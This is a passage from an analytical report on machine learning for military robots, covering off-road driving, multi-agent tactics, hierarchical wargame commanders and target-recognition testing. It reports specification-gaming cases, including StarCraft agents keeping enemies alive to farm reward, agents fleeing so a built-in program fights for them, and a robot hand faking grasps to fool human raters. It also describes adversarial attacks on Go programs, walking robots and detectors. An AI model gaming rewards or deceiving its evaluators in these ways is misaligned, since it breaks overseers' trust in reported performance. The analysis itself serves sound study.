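Their teacher had an easier task. A planning program tried out large numbers of possible paths and gave the teacher a waypoint every six metres, along with detailed local maps. The student received only the distant waypoints and coarser images. Half of its updates, on average, came from its own driving and half from recordings of the teacher. For the recordings, training maximised

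$$\mathbb{E}_{u\sim\mu}\Big[\max\big(0,\ \min(\rho,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{\Delta}\big)\Big],\qquad \rho=\frac{\pi(u\mid o^{S})}{\mu(u\mid o^{T})},\qquad \hat{\Delta}=R-V$$

together with a small bonus for varied actions. The teacher $\mu$ took action $u$ after observing $o^{T}$, and $\rho$ compares the student's probability of taking the same action, given its own observation $o^{S}$, with the teacher's. $R$ is the total reward that the teacher went on to collect, and $V$ is what the student could expect from the same position. If the teacher did no better than that, $\hat{\Delta}$ is zero or negative and the student learns nothing from the example. Learning also stops once $\rho$ exceeds $1+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is 0.5, because the student already favours the action strongly enough.

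Wu and colleagues compared the student with other methods on 31 simulated desert routes. The table gives the share of routes completed.

| Method | Steep slopes | Obstacles | Mixed | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path planner, simulation paused while it computes | 88% | 100% | 87% | 2.02 s |
| Path planner in real time | 38% | 25% | 27% | 0.12 s |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.002 s |
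| Learning from the teacher's recordings alone | 25% | 13% | 7% | 0.002 s |
| TADPO | 75% | 85% | 67% | 0.002 s |

The planner drives better than the student if the simulation pauses for two seconds while the planner computes each decision. TADPO transfers most of the planner's skill to the student, a network that makes decisions a thousand times faster.

The team then retrained the policy in a simulated forest and put it on a Sabercat, a two-ton off-road vehicle, without further training on real data. The vehicle completed an 800-metre track at an average of about 12 kilometres an hour, staying within half a metre of the planned line on average. It did less well with obstacles. Over 12 runs on a 120-metre stretch with randomly placed traffic barrels, it covered an average of 71 per cent of the distance. Wu and colleagues don't report how many runs reached the end, but that average means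 at least four did not. The simulated forest had contained similar barrels, so this was a fairly easy test of unfamiliar obstacles.

### Estimating where a vehicle can go

A vehicle can also learn about terrain from real driving. Triest, Shaban and colleagues (2026), in *TravSUITE*, used about four hours of recordings of skilled drivers in an off-road vehicle, made in all four seasons. Their system divides the surrounding 100 by 100 metres into 40-centimetre cells and predicts a safe speed and a penalty for crossing each one. It learns the penalties by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour. Training adjusts the penalties until the path with the lowest total penalty resembles the one the human took.

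At any moment, bushes, hills or distance hide much of the map. The vehicle usually drove on and recorded what had been hidden, so training can use the later view as the right answer for the earlier one, without anyone having to label images. The network learns to predict the hidden parts of the map.

The system also estimates how uncertain each cost is, by predicting a range of possible costs with a probability for each. Suppose a patch of tall grass has a 90 per cent chance of having a cost of 1 and a 10 per cent chance of hiding a rock with a cost of 10. The average cost is only 1.9. A cautious planner can instead use the average of the worst fifth of outcomes, a measure called conditional value at risk. The rock accounts for half of that fifth, so the cost becomes 5.5 and the planner will probably go around the grass. TravSUITE becomes more cautious when the vehicle is moving fast and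 less cautious when it is making little progress.

Triest and colleagues tested four versions on a snowy 1.4-kilometre course, with a safety operator who took over when a crash seemed imminent or the vehicle got stuck. The version without map-filling needed four interventions, one of them for a collision. The full system with the risk measure needed one and hit nothing. They report 80 per cent fewer navigation errors, but a fall from four interventions to one is 75 per cent. The higher figure seems to count the collision twice. With numbers this small, one chance event could change the ranking.

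The training recordings contained no cones, and the version without the risk measure planned a path straight through a group of them. With the measure, the vehicle drove around them through the grass. An estimate of uncertainty can therefore protect a vehicle from some kinds of distribution shift, but here it also reduced average speed from 4.79 to 4.49 metres a second.

### RACER in the field

DARPA's off-road programme RACER worked at a larger scale. It combined simulation with repeated cycles of field tests (DARPA, *Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency*). Its vehicles first ran with nobody aboard in March 2023, while a safety operator followed in a chase vehicle (DARPA, *RACER's off-road autonomous vehicles teams navigate third test*, 2023). A 12-ton tracked vehicle joined the tests a year later (DARPA, *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion*,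 2024).

In October 2025 army engineers at Fort Hood in Texas paired the heavy vehicle with a rocket-launched explosive line that clears a path through a minefield. In November a cavalry regiment that plays the enemy in exercises at the National Training Center in California sent the light vehicles on long-range reconnaissance. DARPA says that the vehicles crossed complex terrain without human intervention in the programme's final tests. It has not published a failure rate or the distance driven between interventions, so outsiders cannot compare RACER with TravSUITE or tell how often a vehicle got stuck.

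### What the trials leave out

These experiments notably omit mud, which features in the Ukrainian accounts. The nearest evidence is from *SafeMind* (2026), which stress-tested a controller for four-legged robots by, among other things, suddenly lowering the coefficient of friction to below 0.1. The robot avoided failure in all 200 trials, but this was the hardest of the four disturbances and took the longest to recover from, at 1.9 seconds on average. Mud is also deep and sticky as well as slippery, and a map of surface height does not show how far a foot or wheel will sink.

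The experiments only partly cover smoke and damage. The same tests cut off the robot's perception for 300 milliseconds, while a smokescreen can last for minutes. Omni's training varied the settings of its joint motors by up to about 30 per cent, which is much milder than losing a motor to shrapnel. None of the published experiments included live fire or reported deliberate jamming. Jamming would not necessarily stop a vehicle that steers itself between waypoints, but it would cut both humanoids off from the person who tells them where to walk.

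Randomisation prepares a policy for chance disturbances, whereas an enemy who studies the robot will look for the worst ones. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, built such an opponent for ANYmal, a four-legged robot running a walking policy that a team had used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground contest. They trained a second policy to make the robot fall, using small disturbances that robots meet in the field, such as pushes, awkward steering commands and errors in the robot's sense of which way is up. The right sequence of these disturbances made ANYmal fall on flat ground.

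Retraining on the attacks made the policies more robust. *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025) reports similar evidence for a two-legged robot, whose success rate fell to 12 per cent under the noisiest commands if its training had included no such attacks. But in a simpler experiment by Shi and colleagues, a new attacker defeated the retrained policy by pushing from the other side, which the first attacker had not been allowed to do. This shows that retraining may protect only against the attacks that somebody thought of, though it doesn't prove that retraining always leaves another weakness. A real enemy would find it hard to feed false readings into a robot's sensors, but could capture a robot and practise on it.

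### How far simulation replaces experience

For movement, simulation can already supply most of the practice that Hamilton wanted robots to get in virtual testbeds. Omni went through years of simulated falls before it took a real step.

Simulation is much worse for checking whether the practice worked. One of the G1's faults didn't show in its simulated scores but appeared within ten real attempts. People who knew how real robots slip provided the remedy, a penalty for stepping on edges. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend ending the transfer from simulation to reality with tests in the real environment, followed by corrections to the simulator and another round of training.

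The real environment for a soldier robot is the front, where the conditions missing from these experiments all occur together. The one-day retraining that DARPA reports for RACER could be valuable there, because the driving policy could be updated within two days of a failure. That depends on recovering the robot's recordings, which may not be possible if the vehicle is stuck or burning, or if its radio is jammed.

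## Experiments in learning tactics and teamwork

The walking and driving policies described so far each control a single machine. To fight as a unit, machines also have to divide up targets, stay out of each other's way and respond to an opponent who adapts. Researchers have studied these skills almost entirely in games and simulations, most of them far simpler than a battlefield.

### Many learners at once

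*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) introduced a widely used set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate policy controls each unit using only information from within that unit's sight range, so it can't tell whether a missing teammate is dead or out of range. The policies have to learn tactics such as concentrating fire on one enemy without using more shots than it takes to kill it, or retreating just ahead of an enemy so that it gives chase.

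This is harder than training a lone robot because the teammates are changing too. For robot $i$, the chance that an action leads to a new state $x'$ is

$$p_i(x'\mid x,u_i)=\sum_{u_{-i}}p(x'\mid x,u_i,u_{-i})\prod_{j\neq i}\pi_j(u_j\mid x)$$

Here $u_i$ is the robot's own action, $u_{-i}$ the actions of all the others, and $\pi_j$ the policy of robot $j$. The physics, $p$, stays the same, but every update to a teammate's policy changes $p_i$. For example, a dash across open ground may succeed only as long as a teammate's policy provides covering fire.

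The usual remedy is centralised training with decentralised execution. The learning algorithm can use the full state of the battle and every unit's observations in the simulator, but once deployed, each policy receives only its own unit's observations. This would suit ground robots, because their teamwork would not depend on a radio link that the enemy can jam.

Training also requires an opponent. In self-play, a policy trains against copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results in machine learning, describes an experiment in which two teams of agents played hide-and-seek. Without being programmed to do so, the hiders learned to block entrances with boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls. The seekers also learned to "surf" to the hiders' shelter on top of a box, which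 worked only because the simulator let agents push themselves along without touching the ground. A tactic like that would fail when transferred from simulation to a real robot.

### A reward that kept the enemy alive

The StarCraft battles also include a documented case of a badly chosen reward. Rewarding only victory gives most learning methods too little feedback to begin improving, so the designers also rewarded each point of damage to the enemy. Some enemy units have shields that regrow when they haven't been hit for a while. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, told Dharna and colleagues that the policies learned to repeatedly let these units recover their shields and then attack them again, when they could have killed them.

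Some invented numbers show why this maximises reward. Suppose the team has just knocked out an enemy's shield. Killing the enemy now is worth 150 points. If the team waits 20 time steps, the shield regrows, and knocking it out again is worth another 50. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two options compare as follows:

$$\text{kill now: }150\qquad\qquad\text{wait, then kill: }0.99^{20}\times(50+150)\approx 164$$

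Waiting is better because the team has the same choice with the same numbers once the shield is down again. The best policy therefore keeps the enemy alive for as long as the time limit allows.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) describes a safer way to add intermediate rewards, which dates from 1999. The designer gives every state $x$ a value $\phi(x)$, called a potential, and pays the agent $\gamma\phi(x_{t+1})-\phi(x_t)$ at each step. Over a whole fight, all the intermediate terms cancel:

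$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\phi(x_{t+1})-\phi(x_t)\big]=\gamma^T\phi(x_T)-\phi(x_0)$$

If $\phi$ is always zero at the end of a fight, this total depends only on the starting position, so no tactic can increase it. In the shield case, $\phi$ could be the negative of the enemy's remaining shield plus health. The team would then lose about as much reward when a shield regrew as it had earned by depleting it.

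Removing the reward for damage closes only one kind of loophole. In experiments without that reward, the StarCraft agents learned to run out of the area where the training software controlled them. The game's built-in program then took over their units and fought quite well. The rewards rose as if training were working, and the researchers discovered the problem only by watching the battles. Human judges can also be fooled. In another case from Dharna and colleagues, people watched videos of a robot hand and rated how well it grasped objects. The robot learned to hold its claw between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp the object.

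### Commanders and subordinates

Hierarchical learning reduces the number of decisions a system must learn to make correctly. A commander policy chooses goals that take many time steps to reach, and subordinates choose the individual actions. In *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* (2025), Black of the US Marine Corps Warfighting Lab and Darken of the Naval Postgraduate School tested a version in which only the commander learns.

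The battlefield is a board of 10 by 10 hexagons with six or nine units on each side and one or two cities. Each unit starts with 100 strength points and drops out below 50. A side gains points for damaging enemy units and holding cities, and loses points when the enemy does the same. Holding cities can earn up to 960 points over a game. A learned "manager" sends each group of three units to one of 49 areas. The units follow hand-written rules to move there and fight, and the manager chooses again once all its surviving units have arrived.

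If each of nine units can move to any of six neighbouring hexagons or stay put, they have about 40 million possible joint moves each turn. Three managers have only about 118,000 combinations of areas to choose from, and each choice lasts several turns.

Black and Darken compared this hybrid with the hand-written rules alone and with a learned policy that controlled every unit directly. They repeated the training five times with different random scenarios. The table gives the average score over 100,000 games against an opponent that followed the hand-written rules.

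| Training run | Rules alone | Learning alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −19.9 | −572.3 | 692.1 |
| 2 | −63.7 | −366.2 | 671.1 |
| 3 | 162.1 | −334.0 | 580.4 |
| 4 | −117.2 | −693.2 | 13.3 |
| 5 | 262.9 | −1051.1 | 493.1 |

The hybrid averaged 490 and learning alone averaged −603. The paper gives an average of −0.9 for the rules, but the five figures in the table average about 45, which doesn't change the ranking.

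Learning alone did much worse than the simple rules. Darken and Black had succeeded with it on boards of up to 5 by 5, and they expected it to struggle on a board with four times as many hexagons. Its results were still improving when training stopped after ten million steps, so the experiment doesn't prove that it can't work at this size. The comparison may also favour the hybrid, because if a step is one decision, ten million decisions by managers probably cover many more games than ten million moves by single units.

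The test was also easy for the hybrid. Each run trained on ten random scenarios, and the test games used the same random seed and scripted opponent as in training. The results therefore show that a learned manager can beat a predictable enemy in familiar situations, but not how it would do against an enemy with different tactics.

Engineers can train both a commander and the policies it chooses from. In the simulated air battles of *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a learned commander picks which of three learned policies an aircraft should follow and leaves the steering to that policy. It bases the choice on the aircraft, its two closest opponents and its nearest friendly aircraft.

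In *Tactical Decision for Multi–UGV Confrontation with a Vision–Language Model–Based Commander*, Wang, Wu and Chen (2025) used language models to command teams of ground vehicles. One model turns an overhead picture of the battle into a written description. A second, smaller model uses the description to give each vehicle a waypoint and a task, such as attacking, retreating or luring an enemy into an ambush. The researchers trained both models on decisions from an expert system with 11 hand-written rules, one of which is to attack if only one enemy is left.

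The simulated arena is flat, 30 metres long and 16 metres wide, with square obstacles. Every vehicle has the same abilities and a weapon range of one metre, and a single hit eliminates it. The commander sees the whole arena from above, including every enemy, a view that real commanders cannot count on having.

In battles of five against five, the language-model commander won 83 per cent of the time against a rule-based enemy and 80 per cent against one trained by reinforcement learning. The best alternatives won 67 and 72 per cent. Chance could explain part of this lead. When Wang and colleagues pitted each enemy commander against itself, the rule-based one won 58 per cent of the time and the reinforcement-learning one 56 per cent, though equal sides should each win 50 per cent at most. These results were off by six to eight points, and the language model's lead against the reinforcement-learning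 enemy was only eight points.

Slow decisions are a bigger problem. The commander took about 15 seconds per decision, long enough for a vehicle at its top speed of two metres a second to cross the whole arena. Decisions took even longer with seven and nine vehicles a side. Without retraining, the model that describes the picture stayed about 75 per cent accurate with these larger teams, and most of its errors were wrong positions for vehicles that were close together or behind obstacles.

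### Generating a plan for a squad leader

*AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a US Army Cyber Institute prototype for small-unit leaders who have only a few hours to plan. The prototype copies the leader's digital map and plan into a combat simulator. The leader can then play the plan through or ask the system to use reinforcement learning to generate a better one.

The first function works for simple missions. A simulated squad followed the route drawn on the map, which can help a leader estimate how long a movement will take and at what range fighting may start. But the simulation covers one village and two squads of about ten soldiers on foot, without vehicles, artillery or aircraft. The soldiers can't scout ahead or take cover inside buildings. Corbett has not yet tested whether simulating a plan helps leaders plan better.

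Generating plans has not worked so far. Corbett trained a squad to destroy the enemy squad, repeating the training five times with different settings on a desktop computer costing $4,000 to $5,000. Each run finished within Corbett's six-hour limit, but none produced an acceptable attack. In the run with the highest average reward, 8.66, the squad killed no enemies. The only run in which it killed any averaged 2.04, although the two scores aren't strictly comparable because that run left out some of the rewards and penalties.

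Corbett thinks that learning settled too early on a mediocre solution, and the reward values may explain why. Destroying the whole enemy squad earned about 9.5 points, 5 for the squad and 0.45 for each of its ten soldiers. Each decision that brought the friendly squad closer to the enemy earned 0.002 points, and an attempt could last 5,000 decisions, so a squad that kept approaching and never fought could earn up to 10 points. The run that scored 8.66 had no kills, so nearly all its points must have come from approaching. As with the regrowing shields, a small reward meant to guide learning offered more points than the mission did.

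Corbett's next idea, still untested, is to start training from the leader's own plan and improve on it. This would fit the other two studies, where learning did best when it could build on hand-written rules. Hamilton expected robots to be programmed by their own experience, but so far people have had to supply much of the tactical knowledge.

### Copying experience and its faults

An army that copies one robot's training into others, as Hamilton envisages, copies its weaknesses too. Suppose a trick defeats any one robot with probability 0.1. If four robots fail independently, the chance that it defeats all of them is

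$$0.1^4=0.0001$$

If the robots are identical and face the same situation, they all fail together, so the chance that all four fail is 0.1, a thousand times higher than if they failed independently. Real robots with different training would be somewhere in between, because variety protects a unit only as far as it removes shared flaws. If half of each robot's risk comes from a flaw that all four share, for example, the chance that all four fail is about 0.05, almost entirely because of that flaw.

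Variety also makes it more likely that at least one robot fails. With four robots that each have a 0.1 chance of failing, that probability is 0.1 if they are identical but $1-0.9^4$, or about 0.34, if they fail independently. Independent failures are still better if the danger is that the enemy defeats the whole unit, but identical robots are safer by this measure if the danger is that a single robot shoots a civilian. When identical robots do fail, however, they all fail at once.

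Evidence on shared flaws comes from the board game Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacking program trained against KataGo, which learned by self-play and plays better than any human. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. The attacker won 97 per cent of games this way, although amateur players can beat it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent until shortly before it lost the stones.

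The attacker did much worse against two strong programs that other teams had trained separately, winning 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. The programs shared the flaw, but the attacker had only learned to exploit it in KataGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the attacker's games and used it to beat both KataGo and Leela Zero. Other people have since used it to beat ELF OpenGo and several more programs. The attacker's low win rates seem to support Hamilton's proposal for a library of different "personalities", but a human enemy who understood why a trick worked could adapt it as the Go expert did.

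These Go programs came from different teams, so they probably differed more than Hamilton's personalities would. Personalities trained on slightly different testbeds could easily all share a flaw.

An army could also copy a correction to every robot at once, but it might have to keep doing so as new attacks appear. KataGo's developers added positions from the attack to its training, and the original attacker then lost all 50 games against one updated version. After further training, the attacker won 47 per cent of games against the same network, which was set to search more deeply. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that new versions of the attack won 65 and 56 per cent of games after later rounds of repairs.

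### Varied opponents

Variety can help with another weakness of self-play. A policy may learn tactic A to beat B, then C to beat A, then return to B because it beats C, without improving overall. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues addressed this in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* by training AlphaStar, which plays the full game, in a league.

The league's main agents train against themselves and past versions of every player, and they play more often against opponents that beat them. Other agents, called exploiters, train only to find weaknesses, some by playing the current main agents and others by playing the whole league. The main agents have to learn to counter the exploiters' strategies, even if those strategies are easy to beat.

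In a smaller experiment, main agents trained without exploiters reached a rating of 1,540 on the Elo scale used in chess. Adding exploiters of the main agents raised the rating to 1,693, and adding exploiters of the whole league raised it to 1,824. Under the standard Elo formula, an agent rated 1,824 would beat one rated 1,540 about 84 per cent of the time. Agents trained by pure self-play were rated nearly as high as those trained on a mixture of self-play and past opponents, at 1,519 against 1,540, but they forgot more. Their lowest win rate against their own earlier versions averaged 46 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for the mixture.

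AlphaStar outranked 99.8 per cent of ranked human players, but it depended on human experience. Its training started from recordings of people's games, and in a smaller experiment without any human data, its rating was only 149.

AlphaStar's results are good evidence for training against varied opponents, but they provide little evidence about how varied robots would work together in a unit. The league produced one main agent for each of the game's three races, and that agent controlled a whole army by itself, without separate teammates or radio links that could fail. The human opponents didn't know that they were playing AlphaStar. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these matches don't directly measure how well someone could exploit it by playing it repeatedly, as an enemy in a long war would.

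Training a league takes a lot of computing power and time. AlphaStar's league had 12 agents, each trained on 32 specialised chips for 44 days. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt to reproduce the method with fewer resources, in which a single training period for the exploiters took more than ten days.

### Varied teammates

Robots with different training may not work well together. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives an example from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. Two agents that train together might learn that the hint "blue" means "play your first card". They would then play well with each other, but a partner who hadn't learned the convention would misunderstand the hint.

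Researchers mix agents from separate training runs to measure how much worse they play with unfamiliar partners. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) found that agents from a strong existing method played well with copies of themselves but failed with agents from other runs of the same method. Its proposed training method, Other-Play, discourages arbitrary conventions. This helped, but a large gap remained with three players. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that Other-Play agents scored 23.98 out of 25 with copies of themselves, 17.36 with agents from other runs, and only 12.18 with a bot that imitates human players. The paper's own method taught agents to rely less on conventions, which greatly reduced the loss from mixing training runs.

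Small differences in programming seem to matter much less. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) trained Other-Play agents for another cooperative game, using 11 working versions of the code. Agents from separate runs of the same version averaged 4.89 when playing together, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85, not a meaningful difference. The study covered only one game and one method.

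The Hanabi results are evidence against assembling a unit from robots that have never trained together. Hamilton says robots need to learn what to expect from their comrades, so the personalities in a library could train in mixed teams. But the number of possible mixes grows quickly. With five personalities, a four-robot team can have 70 different compositions, compared with five if all its robots must have the same personality.

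A unit of robots with different personalities is harder to predict. A commander who has seen how one robot reacts to smoke or a blocked road has a good idea of how its copies will react, but in a mixed team the commander must know how each robot behaves and how those behaviors combine. Hamilton accepts that in simple cases a single best personality may be enough for all robots of one type. For supply runs and other work in which the robots hardly interact, variety may not be worth the testing.

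## Tests of target recognition

In most of the simulated battles described above, the software gave each policy the correct identity of every unit in view. A real robot has to identify what is in front of it from camera, infrared or radar images, and its recogniser will sometimes be wrong. Even when a recogniser has excellent test scores, half the people it identifies as combatants can be civilians.

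### How testers score a recogniser

Training a recogniser takes many labelled images. A single algorithm for Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that finds objects in drone and satellite images, might need 10,000, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book about the project. Images of soldiers and enemy equipment are scarce, so developers sometimes make their own. For the public dataset *Military objects in military environments*, researchers collected 982 images of soldiers by dressing video-game characters in military gear.

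Testers then run the trained program on labelled pictures it was not trained on. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of work on radar images, divides the task into detection (finding places where a target may be) and classification (deciding what kind of target it is). A program can be good at one and bad at the other.

For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a person is a combatant, testers can calculate three rates:

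$$\text{detection rate}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}\qquad\text{false alarm rate}=\frac{FP}{FP+TN}\qquad\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

$TP$ is the number of combatants the program flags, and $FN$ is the number it misses. $FP$ is the number of other people it flags, and $TN$ is the number it does not flag. The detection rate is also called sensitivity or recall. Precision is the share of flagged people who are combatants, which is what someone deciding whether to fire most needs to know. It depends on the other two rates and on how common combatants are.

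Suppose a robot watches 1,000 people, of whom 20 are combatants, and its recogniser has a detection rate of 95 per cent and a false alarm rate of 2 per cent. It flags 19 of the 20 combatants. It also flags 2 per cent of the other 980 people, which is about 20. So about half of the people it flags are not combatants. In general, if $b$ is the share of combatants, $s$ the detection rate and $f$ the false alarm rate,

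$$\text{precision}=\frac{s\,b}{s\,b+f\,(1-b)}=\frac{0.95\times0.02}{0.95\times0.02+0.02\times0.98}\approx0.49$$

The same program would have a precision of 98 per cent if half the people in the test pictures were combatants. For it to reach even 95 per cent precision among the original 1,000 people, its false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1 per cent without any loss of detections.

Overall accuracy is even less informative, because a program that never flagged anyone would classify 98 per cent of the people correctly, compared with 97.9 per cent for this recogniser.

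Tests of object recognisers usually report mean average precision, or mAP. Average precision is the mean precision for one class of object over the whole range of detection rates, so it covers every confidence threshold. mAP is the mean of these scores across classes. Stricter versions also average over several requirements for how closely the program's box must overlap the true outline. A perfect score is 100, but a score of 87 does not mean that the program found 87 per cent of the targets.

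Mean average precision (mAP), which summarizes results across many confidence thresholds, is a reasonable way to compare programs, but a robot in the field runs at one threshold. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that papers on recognition in bad weather usually report mAP and not the results at a threshold somebody would use.

Confidence scores can mislead too. A rule such as "report only targets above 90 per cent" makes sense if about nine in ten of those answers are right. In 2021 Daniel Simpson, a US Air Force general, described a test of an experimental program that had learned from a sensor viewing a single missile at an oblique angle. The program then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that its answers were right about 25 per cent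 of the time while its confidence scores implied 90 per cent, so a minimum confidence level would have given little protection.

### Camouflage, weather and unfamiliar equipment

The change of sensor angle is an example of distribution shift. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) distinguishes changes in conditions, such as rain, from classes of object that were absent from training. New equipment belongs to the second group, and a recogniser will either fail to detect it or label it as something familiar. Engineers can add a check for unfamiliar inputs, but often no single threshold perfectly separates them from familiar ones.

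The most informative military test measured how camouflage affects recognition. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a recogniser on 360 pictures of 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle. Its mean average precision (mAP) was 86.6 on similar pictures but 56.8 on 303 real photographs of camouflaged vehicles. Foliage lowered the score most, followed by netting. Multi-spectral camouflage, which changes a vehicle's surface more than its outline, lowered it least.

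Most of these photographs were close-ups taken from the ground, so the vehicles were still easy to find. The recogniser mainly had difficulty telling similar types apart. Confusing them can be a serious error, because the types included the American M1A2 tank and the Russian T-90. At long range, camouflage would probably make the vehicles harder to find as well.

When the researchers added artificially camouflaged pictures to the training set, the score on real camouflage rose to 69.9. This recovered 44 per cent of the loss and did not reduce the score on uncamouflaged vehicles. But it helped only with foliage and netting, which the image-editing software could imitate well. Stein and colleagues used one type of detector and a small, uneven set of test pictures, so the exact figures may not carry over to other systems. The lower score on camouflaged vehicles fits the experience of Matviyuk,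 a Ukrainian weapon maker, who told Air Force Times that autonomous targeting is effective in massive offensives "where targets are not camouflaged".

Most evidence on how weather affects object detection comes from research on driverless cars. Camera-based detectors with a fixed threshold miss more objects in bad weather. However, the test sets are small, and one of the standard sets for fog contains 101 real images. There appears to be no published test of a target recogniser in battlefield smoke.

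Maven has been used more in war than any of these laboratory systems. Its algorithms struggled with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets, according to *Point, click, destroy*. Reports of its early performance seem to conflict. Trajectory's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that its accuracy was about 80 per cent one week after combat trials began. Kraus (2026) writes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, another review of Manson's book, that more than half of the early detections were wrong.

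Both figures could be correct if they measure different things. A program may correctly name 80 per cent of the objects in labelled pictures and still produce mostly false detections when it scans hours of nearly empty landscape. Such a program can still be useful. During one live raid, a Maven algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed.

### The Marines and the cardboard box

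Recognisers have to cope with soldiers who deliberately try to fool them, as well as with weather. Paul Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds* recounts a test in DARPA's Squad X programme, which was developing sensors to detect people approaching a squad. Marines spent six days walking around in front of the system to provide training data. On the seventh day, eight of them tried to get close enough to touch the robot without being detected, and all eight succeeded.

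Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells how the Marines did it. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, another pair approached under a cardboard box, giggling audibly, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. The system had learned to recognise people walking, and none of these Marines looked like that. It detected no one in the game, regardless of how well it had performed during the six days of walking.

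The story comes from Phil Root, a DARPA official, not from a published experiment, and it doesn't include a false alarm rate or a threshold. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not reflect what AI could do by 2023. The developers could have added boxes and fir trees to the training data, much as KataGo's developers added positions from the attack that beat it, but the Marines could then have tried something else. The Marines found three tricks in just a day, none of which would have fooled an alert human sentry.

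*Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) reports that an attack meant to deceive detectors that combine visible and infrared images still succeeded more than half the time against each of three common defences.

Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, argue that deliberate attacks on the software's weaknesses change the debate about human control of weapons, because until recently hardly anyone had considered that an enemy might attempt them. Human approval is a better safeguard if the operator has an independent view of the scene. An operator who receives only a cropped picture of each detection, as at Fort Knox, will not see a person the software fails to detect, such as the one hidden under a box.

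### Right once and right every time

Developers have started using general-purpose AI models to direct robots, as in Scout AI's trial. These models were trained on a far wider range of pictures than a recogniser trained on a few hundred vehicles. They would probably do much better at detecting a person walking inside a cardboard box, but their results are still inconsistent.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8 per cent when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of all wrong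 answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less with pictures than with text.

The researchers deliberately built each family in the exam from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong, so these results overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general.

Consistency matters more for a sentry than for a chatbot because a sentry makes the same kind of judgement all day. If a robot is right 97 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 100 judgements without a mistake:

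$$0.97^{100}\approx0.05$$

Real errors tend to cluster on particular scenes, so the chance of a day without errors is probably higher. But a robot that misreads one kind of scene will misread it repeatedly, and so will every copy of that robot.

### Recognising surrender

These tests all measure whether a system can identify an object, but whether a soldier may attack a person often depends on what the person is doing and why. Trabucco and Heller's *Beyond the Ban* describes a group of civilian women cutting grass with metal sickles in an area where enemy forces have attacked before. An attacker has to see that the women are not wearing uniforms or fighters' insignia, that they are holding sickles rather than rifles, and that they are cutting grass rather than digging a fighting position. A recogniser could identify the sickles correctly and still mistake the cutting for digging. The base-rate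 example above understated this difficulty because it assumed that "combatant" was a visible property like "truck".

Sparrow (2015) argues in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* that surrender is even harder to recognize. Picking out an enemy soldier may be feasible, but a robot must also notice that the soldier has dropped a weapon, left cover and raised both hands. The signals also vary with the situation, so the robot has to interpret intentions. Sparrow saw no reason why this should be impossible in principle, but expected it to remain difficult for perhaps several decades. Computer vision has since improved greatly, which weakens his argument about perceiving the signals more than his argument about interpreting them in context.

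Wood (2025) argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that a machine needs to recognise established signals of surrender, such as a white flag or raised hands, rather than infer a soldier's intentions. This is because the law of war protects soldiers who clearly express an intention to surrender. Wood says machines can recognise these signals reliably and some existing weapons already do. The support for this claim is thin, since a footnote refers to claims about South Korean sentry guns in two articles from 2015 and cites no test results.

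The soldiers who surrendered to robots carrying explosives in Ukraine in 2025 used a cardboard sign. Current models can easily read a sign, which supports Wood's position. But a robot would still have to determine whether the sign applied to everyone in the trench, and whether a man who then climbed out holding something was still surrendering.

No published experiment appears to have measured how often a machine correctly recognises surrender, incapacity or civilian status. The closest is a demonstration in *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021), in which a standard detector found the Red Cross markings on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital. The paper also discusses surrendering and incapacitated people, but does not test recognition of them. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) notes that surrendering, wounded and unarmed people mostly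 carry no emblem, so an autonomous weapon would have to infer their status.

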